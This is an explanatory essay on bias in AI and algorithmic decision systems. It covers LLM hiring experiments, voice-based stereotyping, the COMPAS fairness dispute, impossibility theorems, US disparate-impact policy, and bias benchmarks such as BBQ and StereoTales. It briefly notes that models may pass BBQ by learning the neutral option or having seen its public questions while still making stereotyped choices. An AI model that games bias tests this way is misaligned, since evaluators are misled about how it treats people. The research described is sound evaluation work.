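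ChatGPT then scored all the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. The gaps were a few points at most. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men, so the model did not penalize women at every age.

The stereotype appears at every step, which is good evidence of a causal chain, but each step was measured separately. Guilbeault and colleagues did not have ChatGPT's training data, and they leave the causal mechanism to future work. They say that ChatGPT amplifies the bias, which is true relative to a workforce with no age gap. Nobody can tell whether it amplifies the bias in its training data, and the 1.6-year gap in the résumés is smaller than any of the three celebrity gaps.

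### Biases that are not in the training data

A model can also form a bias from the results of its own decisions. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player is a hiring consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills one vacancy by choosing among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player then learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player is not told this.

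Suppose the model's first doctor is a Tufa and succeeds. It now has one good result for Tufa doctors and no results for anyone else, so it picks a Tufa again for the next medical job, and that doctor will probably succeed too. Because it never hires an Aima doctor, it gets no evidence that they do just as well. An early failure can shut a group out in the same way. None of this lowers the model's average score, since any sequence of choices earns 36 points on average, but the groups end up in different kinds of work.

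The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes according to how warm and how competent people think the workers are. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both. If p is the share of a group's hires that fall in a given class, the stratification index is

2 + Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the four classes and then averaged over the groups and the games. It is 0 if every group's hires spread evenly, 1 if they split equally between two classes and 2 if each group works in only one class.

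| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment does not produce an index of zero because a group with about ten hires is rarely spread perfectly evenly. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors. The index for Claude Sonnet 4 was more than eight times that for Claude 3 Haiku when both answered without writing out their reasoning. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

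"Reproduction" does not describe this result, because no training text records how well Tufas do as doctors. The winners and losers also changed from game to game, about as much as they did with human players. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, because its assignments were more alike across games when it answered without reasoning. The groups' names or their order on the list may therefore have played some part. The tendency to stick with an early success may itself come from training, and people share it, but it does not determine which group will lose.

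Telling the models to be fair helped only somewhat. Wu and colleagues had more success with a bonus for variety, which gave one extra point for the first hire from a group in a class of jobs, half a point for the next, a third for the one after, and so on. Most models then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would, presumably because trying a new group now earned extra points. If groups really differed, for example in education, the bonus could reduce the number of successful hires.

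It is less clear how much of this would carry over to real decisions. In a similar game about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Real employers know far more about an applicant than which group they belong to. The models also stratified less when only 10% of hires succeeded, because an early choice was less likely to succeed.

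*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) gives another reason for caution about games. It found that arbitrary labels can produce favouritism, but that the size of the effect depends heavily on the rules. Eight copies of a model, in two groups with arbitrary names, shared out points over ten rounds. When a player had to give all ten points away, a typical model gave its own group about 6 points more than the other. When players could keep points for themselves, this fell to about 2. The history of the game still had a large effect, about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 models.

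### Bias from the sound of a voice

The same model can be more biased when people speak to it than when they type. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that process speech directly instead of turning it into text first. They used 1,370 recordings in which men and women of similar age and accent said the same words. For each recording, the model had to choose which of two terms described the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant".

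Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest bias. For professions, its odds of choosing the stereotypically male term were about 1.9 times as high for men's voices as for women's. When it received the same words as text, with a typical male or female name in front, the ratio was about 1.3. Voice produced more bias than text in every model except GPT-4o Audio, which declines to guess a speaker's gender.

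Three models showed no significant bias. Two of them, Llama-Omni and Voxtral, could not reliably tell men's voices from women's, with accuracies of 36% and 53.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 99% of the time. A model has to detect a speaker's gender before it can stereotype by it, and some standard tests of audio models give higher scores for that ability.

The researchers also edited the recordings, which gives stronger evidence about the cause. They lowered the pitch of the highest voices to that of the lowest without changing the words. Gemini then chose the stereotypically female adjective 47.1% of the time, almost the same as the 46.6% for naturally low voices. Pitch alone can therefore change the answer, and it could affect a man with a high voice as well as a woman.

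Holtermann and colleagues use "amplify" to mean that bias increases from text to voice, not from training data to outputs. The increase may simply occur because a voice is a clearer sign of gender than a first name. The test also forced the models to characterise a stranger, which few users would ask for. The difference between text and voice matters mainly because people can leave out their gender when they type but usually cannot hide it when they speak. In the same team's survey of 1,000 Americans, 43.6% said they would avoid voice systems that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity.

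### When people adopt a system's bias

Experiments suggest that biased outputs often influence the people who see them. In *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot report a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. People who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves, and the effect was larger than in interactions between people. Participants were often unaware of how much the system had influenced them.

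Participants were less likely to follow the system's judgements when researchers told them the judgements came from another person, according to The Debrief. The influence can also improve people's judgement, since those who interacted with accurate systems made better judgements.

Image search can shift beliefs in a similar way. In another part of the work on age and gender, 459 Americans searched Google for pictures of either occupations or, in the comparison group, unrelated things such as apples. Those who picked a picture of a woman for an occupation then guessed that people in it were 1.75 years younger on average than the comparison group did. Those who picked a man guessed 0.64 years older. Because participants chose their own pictures, some of the difference may reflect what they already believed.

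Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants with the help of a simulated AI system. With no advice, or with advice that favoured no race, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time. This result suggests that human review, a common safeguard against biased software, can be weak.

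Such decisions can become training data for a later model. If an employer trains its next screening model on records of whom its recruiters hired, the new model learns from choices that the old one influenced. The same can happen with text. In the nurse example with T = 0.5, the first model writes "she" 84% of the time, and a second model trained only on the first one's text would write it about 97% of the time. Mixing in human writing would slow this drift, and a model that suppressed the association would shift later data in the opposite direction.

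## When a difference between groups is unfair

Men commit most violent crime, so an accurate forecast of who will commit violent crime flags more men than women. Few people would call the forecast biased against men for that reason alone. This disparity is a bias only if the forecast should have been different, which cannot be determined from statistics alone. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, therefore discusses the moral grounds for objecting to group differences separately from the ways of measuring them.

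Four standards come up most often. Suppose a court uses a predictive system that flags defendants as likely to reoffend.

Treating like cases alike requires making the same prediction for two defendants who are alike in every relevant respect. Changing only the name on a job application tests for this kind of equal treatment in hiring. It is hard to judge which respects are relevant, because the same arrest record can mean different things in neighbourhoods that are policed differently.

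Equal outcomes, or statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group. This is a weak general rule, because even a perfect forecaster would break it whenever the groups really reoffend at different rates. It makes more sense where the groups do not differ in what the system is meant to predict, as with the equally creditworthy borrowers in the two postcodes.

The standard of equal error rates compares people who later behave in the same way. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the system should wrongly flag the same share of each group (the false positive rate). Among those who do reoffend, it should miss the same share of each group (the false negative rate).

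Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. If a calibrated tool gives 100 Black defendants and 100 white defendants a 70% chance of reoffending, about 70 people in each group will reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used by American courts, was biased against Black people. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that covers topics including previous arrests, housing and crime among friends and family, but does not ask about race. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score.

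Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was about equally accurate for both groups. Another research team added that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the figures in the first three rows below, counting a score above 4 as high risk. The last row follows from those figures.

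| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | about 62% | about 59% |

ProPublica's case rests on the two middle rows and Northpointe's on figures like those in the last. Neither side had its numbers wrong.

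How these errors affect defendants depends on what courts do with a flag. If a judge jailed every flagged defendant for a year and released everyone else, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend on average 0.22 years, or about two and a half months, longer in jail than their white counterparts. Chouldechova also found that the gap in false positives persisted among people with short records who were charged with minor offences, so longer criminal histories do not fully explain it. If a court used the same flag to offer drug treatment or housing, though, a false positive could benefit the defendant.

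### Why both sides could be right

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rightly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
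| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The tool is four times as likely to flag someone who won't reoffend in group A as in group B, even though it catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there and makes more mistakes, and those mistakes fall on fewer people who won't reoffend.

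Chouldechova puts this in one equation. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flags that are right (the positive predictive value), FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a share p of a group reoffends, the tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV, where PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p gives the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people who do not reoffend but are flagged. With p / (1 − p) as the first factor, the FPR is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10% for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ.

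One could instead require equal error rates. Suppose that in both groups the tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else. In group A, 30 flags are then right and 10 are wrong, so 75% are right. In group B, 12 are right and 16 are wrong, so only 43% are right. A flag would no longer mean the same thing for both groups, and a judge who knew this would have good reason to take it less seriously for someone in group B.

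Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered a calibrated score that also gives reoffenders in both groups the same average score, x, and gives everyone else the same average score, y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its reoffending rate, so

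p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x).

If p is 50%, y must equal 1 − x, and if p is 20%, y must equal (1 − x)/4. Both can hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the tool predicts everyone's conduct perfectly. So calibration and equal average scores are compatible only when the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The same exceptions apply to Chouldechova's result. Neither proof depends on how anyone makes the predictions, so the conflict would remain if judges relied on their own judgment.

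However, the theorem does not justify the whole COMPAS gap. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of Black reoffenders as white ones (52%), and its flags had been as reliable for Black defendants as they were for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 37%, according to the equation, rather than 45%. Part of the gap therefore arose because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones. That difference is hard to remove without giving the two groups different cut-off scores.

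### Does fairness require equal error rates?

A developer can equalise error rates by making a tool worse. In the example above, the tool could wrongly flag another 24 harmless people in group B, which would raise its false positive rate to 40%, the same as group A's, without helping anyone in group A. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the announcement of his talks at Columbia University, Sharad Goel makes the stronger claim that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. For instance, if a court raised the cut-off for one group, it would jail fewer harmless members of that group but also release more people who go on to offend, perhaps against their own neighbours.

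The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven statistical standards, including equal outcomes and equal error rates, and argues that fairness requires none of them except perhaps calibration. The argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair system can break a standard, fairness does not require that standard.
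2. A certain system for predicting coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That system can break every one of the standards except calibration.

In his example, each person receives a coin at random, with a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into one of two rooms. The system reads the label, uses it as the score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It takes no account of the room. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict:

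| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People with a prediction of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

All the results differ between the rooms even though heads are equally common in both, so unequal reoffending rates are not the only source of such gaps. Room A happens to contain clear cases, while room B contains close calls. Any predictor makes more mistakes on close calls, so room B has more errors even though no one has treated anybody there unfairly.

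Premise 1 is a point of logic and premise 3 is arithmetic, so critics have to attack premise 2 or limit what follows from it. Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi take the second approach. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises their view that morally different kinds of prediction need different standards. A label describes the one coin that a person holds, whereas a risk tool's prediction about a person is based on what happened to other people with similar answers, so that person may be owed something that a coin holder is not.

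Hedden partly answers this by imagining a calibrated system that predicts real reoffending from real records, with the people it assesses divided at random between two rooms. Its error rates may still differ by room, but no one is treated unfairly because of their room. The argument therefore works without coins, but it still requires random assignment, and Hedden accepts that race is different because it affects both how people live and what their records contain. His argument refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but a narrower claim about groups with a history of oppression could still be true. He also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness.

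Calibration alone doesn't show that a tool is fair either. A tool that gave everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated if those were the groups' actual rates, yet it would judge each person only by group. Calibration also depends on what the tool predicts, so a tool that predicts a poor proxy, as the hospital program did with cost, can be well calibrated and still treat a group unfairly. COMPAS has a similar weakness, because the records of who reoffended depend partly on whom the police arrest. If those records overstate the difference between the groups, good calibration on them is a much weaker defence than Northpointe supposed.

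Calibration can even conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines that the coins have lost their labels, and people know only that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are then 10% for room A and 30% for room B, so the system has to use the room. Hedden would rather give up the ban on using group membership than give up calibration. Many people would resist this if the rooms were races, and in practice it is usually better to collect more information about each person.

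### Accurate but still objectionable

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Philosophers use the case, which Hedden also cites, because her guess may have been statistically sound. If nine in ten Black men in the building were staff, someone who assumed that any one of them was staff would be right nine times in ten.

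Some philosophers hold that the belief would have wronged Franklin even if she had never acted on it. Others would say that the request wronged him. On either view, he was wronged even if the statistic was accurate, and a perfectly calibrated system could make the same inference.

But every prediction about a person draws on what happened to others, so the objection cannot be to generalising itself. Car insurers charge young drivers more, and many people accept it. Everyone is young at some point, and an insurer may have little else to go on with a new driver. The woman at the club could have looked at how Franklin was dressed or asked him. Her mistake also repeated an old insult, and the same people would suffer such mistakes again and again. The case against an accurate generalisation is therefore strongest when better evidence about the individual is easy to get and the errors are demeaning.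 That is a moral judgment about a particular use, and it cannot be derived from an error rate.

### When ignoring a difference is the mistake

A model can also go wrong by treating groups alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the compulsory military draft in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. A model that gives the same answer for both gets the law wrong. In another of their examples, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, so a content filter that weighs the two insults equally would miss that difference in harm.

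Wang and colleagues call the ability to make such distinctions difference awareness. They tested ten models on about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios and found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness. They also found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at it. This is plausible, since a model that has learned never to distinguish between men and women will also treat them the same when asked about the military draft, where the correct answer depends on sex.

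Their tests separate questions of fact, questions of value, and questions about associations between groups and other things. A wrong answer about the draft is an error, but a "wrong" answer about which insult is worse may only mean that the model's ranking of the harms, or that of the people who trained it, differs from the researchers'.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation for poor results, proposing that models can often identify the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. To test this, the researchers had models first identify any group differences that mattered, then make the decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision in one step, even when the one-step prompt included simulated leaks from the test. The result fits the proposed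 explanation but does not prove it, because breaking a hard question into steps helps with many tasks.

This doesn't justify every group-based adjustment, as the race corrections in medical formulas show. Someone still has to establish that the difference between groups is real and relevant to the decision.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two concepts of discrimination, which roughly match the split between equal treatment and equal outcomes. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when an employer tells a screening program to reject women. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*, a guide by the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer,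 gives the example of a job requirement to lift 100 pounds. Such a requirement would exclude more women than men, and it is lawful only if the business needs it.

The idea comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

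Congress wrote the theory of disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A worker who sues must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

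Disparate impact is usually the more useful theory for software, because a trained model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The law does not forbid every disparity, though, and it has never required equal error rates or calibration as such. The better prediction target for the hospital program is the kind of alternative required at the last step, but a rejected job applicant rarely has the kind of access that Obermeyer's team needed to find it.

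The two theories can also conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit, so discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. A developer who adjusts a hiring model to narrow a racial gap could face a similar argument.

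### US federal policy since April 2025

Since April 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which President Trump signed on April 23, makes it national policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. It tells every agency to give such enforcement low priority, orders reviews of pending cases in employment, housing and credit, and tells the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose this liability. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an account by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases within about a month.

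In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers organisations with federal funding. Only the government could enforce the rules on disparate impact, because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under them. After the change, no one could challenge disparate impact under the department's rules.

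Title VII is different, because workers can sue their employers themselves. The most important document on it is a June 9, 2026 memo, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its leading example of this pressure is *Ricci*.

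The office would keep disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, but would require much more of workers. Employers would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless they had no plausible connection to the work. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and identify an equally effective alternative. This is a strained reading of a statute that uses the word "necessity", since many convenient practices are unnecessary. It would also leave little of the theory to apply to hiring software, because almost any model that predicts something about past employees has a plausible connection to the job.

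The memo does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and it cannot overturn *Griggs* or the 1991 act. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as they have in the case against the hiring-software company Workday, and state laws still apply. But defendants will probably repeat the memo's arguments, and a court could accept them.

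Other agencies have moved the same way:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its rule on credit discrimination with effect from July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. The new rule takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. A lawsuit seeks to overturn it, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports.
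- The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

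These changes could also affect how much anyone knows about bias in hiring software. Employers used to have a clear legal reason to compare how a screening tool treated different groups. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June memo makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing. An employer that finds a gap and uses race to correct it risks a disparate-treatment claim, but one that never tests may still lose a private disparate-impact suit.

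## Tests for stereotypes in what models say

An employer can check a screening model by comparing the scores it gives to different groups. Language models are harder to check, because a stereotype can be spread across thousands of texts that each look harmless. Researchers have several kinds of test that measure such patterns, and the same model can look nearly unbiased on one and heavily biased on another.

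### Word associations

The oldest of these tests comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys, and they tend to be faster when negative words share a key with a marginalised group. When Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan looked for such associations in word embeddings in 2017, they replaced reaction times with distances between vectors. Let s be a name's average similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant words. The effect size is

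d = (mean s of white names − mean s of Black names) / standard deviation of s over all the names.

If the two means are 0.08 and 0 and the standard deviation is 0.05, d is 1.6. A d of 0 would mean no difference, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

Outsiders can rarely calculate d for a commercial model, because they don't have its vectors. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, got around this by putting the task in a prompt. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two labels after each. In one test the labels were "girl" and "boy" and the words were school subjects. The score is

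bias = (humanities given to "girl" / all subjects given to "girl") + (sciences given to "boy" / all subjects given to "boy") − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one answer, GPT-4 matched "girl" with five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" with the reverse, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the labels were "white" and "black", it put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, for a score of 1.

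Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes and found a significant association for 19 of them. The larger models tended to show more bias. The strongest racial results came from the word "black". Names of African origin produced a smaller bias, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none. "Black" is also a colour word with old negative senses in English, so part of the bias it produced may have little to do with race. The models also tended to favour gay people, so they did not repeat every prejudice in society.

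### Paired sentences and BBQ

Another kind of test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as the made-up pair "Women are bad drivers" and "Men are bad drivers", and counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. The small Qwen3 model's scores of 57.5% and 67.5% came from tests like this. The best-known collections of such pairs are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The ideal score is 50%, but a biased model can also get it by strongly favoring the stereotype in half the pairs and its opposite in the other half.

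The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, uses short scenes followed by multiple-choice questions. Bai and colleagues cite an item about two unemployed people, one Black and one white, with the question "who didn't work hard enough to keep their job?" In the ambiguous version, the scene gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version adds facts that settle the question, sometimes in line with the stereotype and sometimes against it. A model that always declined to choose would answer every ambiguous question correctly but fail the clear ones.

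BBQ also has a bias score, based on the answers that name a person. The score is twice the share of those answers that fit the stereotype, minus one. For ambiguous questions, this result is multiplied by the error rate. If a model wrongly names someone in 10% of ambiguous questions, and 80% of those answers fit the stereotype, its score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.06.

Current models make so few errors on ambiguous questions that their bias scores are close to zero. GPT-4 gave the neutral answer to 98% of the ambiguous questions in Bai and colleagues' test. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 99.7% on BBQ for Claude Opus and lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 among the other models that score near the maximum. At 99.7% accuracy on ambiguous questions, the bias score could not exceed 0.003 even if every remaining error fitted a stereotype, and differences that small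 can't be used to rank models. Developers still have a good reason to run BBQ, because it can show that a new model is worse than the last one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) still includes it.

A near-perfect score on BBQ is also weak evidence of how a model will behave on other tasks. BBQ questions present a stereotype and an obvious way to avoid it, so a model can learn to pick the neutral option while still associating the group with the stereotype. The questions have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them.

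### Stereotyped choices by models that pass

GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. Bai and colleagues then had it write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. When it had to assign a secretary's job and an executive's job between a Black candidate and a white candidate, it was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for secretary and the white candidate for executive.

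Across the eight models, such choices showed a significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Most of these biases disadvantaged the marginalised group, but the models favoured gay candidates. The models declined about 20% of these prompts but none of the word lists. The bias was smaller when the prompt described only one person. GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and 100% of the time when asked about the humanities.

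Bai and colleagues also tested whether the word lists predict the choices. Each one-point increase in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, and the choices used the same themes as the word lists, so it may have just kept to the pattern of its first answer. The experiment is convincing evidence that a model can pass BBQ and still make stereotyped choices, but much weaker evidence that a word list can predict how a model will treat a real applicant. The main results also come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

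### Stereotypes in stories

StereoTales tests whether models produce stereotypes without being asked about them. Its makers, most of whom work at the AI testing company Giskard, had 23 models write stories of about 200 words. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. With 79 traits and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, and the 23 models together wrote over 650,000. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand. Three language models then read every story and recorded the character's other traits, including age, religion, education and job.

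The researchers kept an association if it was statistically significant and had a "lift" of at least 2. Lift is the share of characters with the second trait among those given the first, divided by the share among characters in general. If 5% of all characters are Jewish but 15% of the rich ones are, the lift is 3. An online summary by Le Jeune and colleagues includes these examples:

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the model added | Models | Lift |
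|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 of 23 | 2.9 |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 of 23 | 2.6 |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 of 23 | 3.7 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 of 23 | 3.5 |

The researchers recruited 247 people in Britain to rate the associations, with about eight people rating each one. They counted an association as harmful if the median rater agreed that it reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced some harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 harmless ones, such as linking farming with the countryside. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. More capable models did no better, and may have done slightly worse.

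About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so an English-only test would miss many of them. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries.

The associations rated harmful range from the link between high income and being Jewish, which repeats an old antisemitic idea, to the link between low income and less education, which is accurate on average. The raters judged whether an association reinforced a stereotype, and an accurate one can do that. Lift compares a model's characters only with its other characters, so it can't show whether the model reproduces a pattern in society or amplifies it. British raters may also be poor judges of what is harmful in Hindi or Arabic.

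The threshold probably also hides many gender stereotypes. According to the online summary, about 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women. Even if every secretary in its stories were a woman, the lift from secretary to woman would be only about 1.7 (100/60), too low to count. The association from woman to secretary can still pass the threshold, but the small number of gender stereotypes on the list is not good evidence that models have few of them.

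Prompts that specifically forbade stereotyped characters produced fewer harmful associations than neutral prompts, but prompts that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters did not.

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, used stories to test 20 models that accept images. Older tests pair a photograph with a question, such as whether the person is a chief executive or a secretary, which many models now refuse to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100% of a sample of prompts from four such tests, which left too few answers to measure. Hirota and colleagues attached a photograph as if it were the user's own and gave the model a task unrelated to the photograph, and no model refused.

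The tasks were to write a story about an imaginary person, to explain a technical term, and to answer exam questions. Scores run from 0 for no difference between groups of users to 100, and these are the averages over gender and race:

| Task | All models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 27.23 | 15.67 |
| Explanations | 4.67 | 4.10 |
| Exam questions | 1.48 | 0.43 |

In stories, for example, GPT-4o made characters mechanics when the user was male and nurses when the user was female. Hirota and colleagues conclude that bias grows as tasks become more open-ended. That is plausible, but the three rows measure different things: the jobs and other traits of characters, which explanations are more technical, and gaps in exam accuracy. The scores of 27 for stories and 1.5 for exams are therefore not directly comparable. Chance will also produce some differences in stories, especially for jobs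 that come up rarely.

A model's score on one task did little to predict its score on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. A developer who found no difference in exam accuracy would have learned almost nothing about bias in the model's stories.

### Covert bias through dialect

Overt bias appears when a prompt names a group, and covert bias appears when the prompt only signals the group. The best-studied signal is African American English, and Valentin Hofmann and colleagues introduced an influential test for this bias in 2024. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. The researchers gave language models a text in either African American English or standard English, such as "he be working late" or "he usually works late", followed by "A person who says this is", and compared the probabilities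 of the possible next words.

For a word such as "lazy", the score is the average over all text pairs of

log (probability after the dialect text / probability after the standard text).

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect text and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means the word tends to be more probable after the dialect text.

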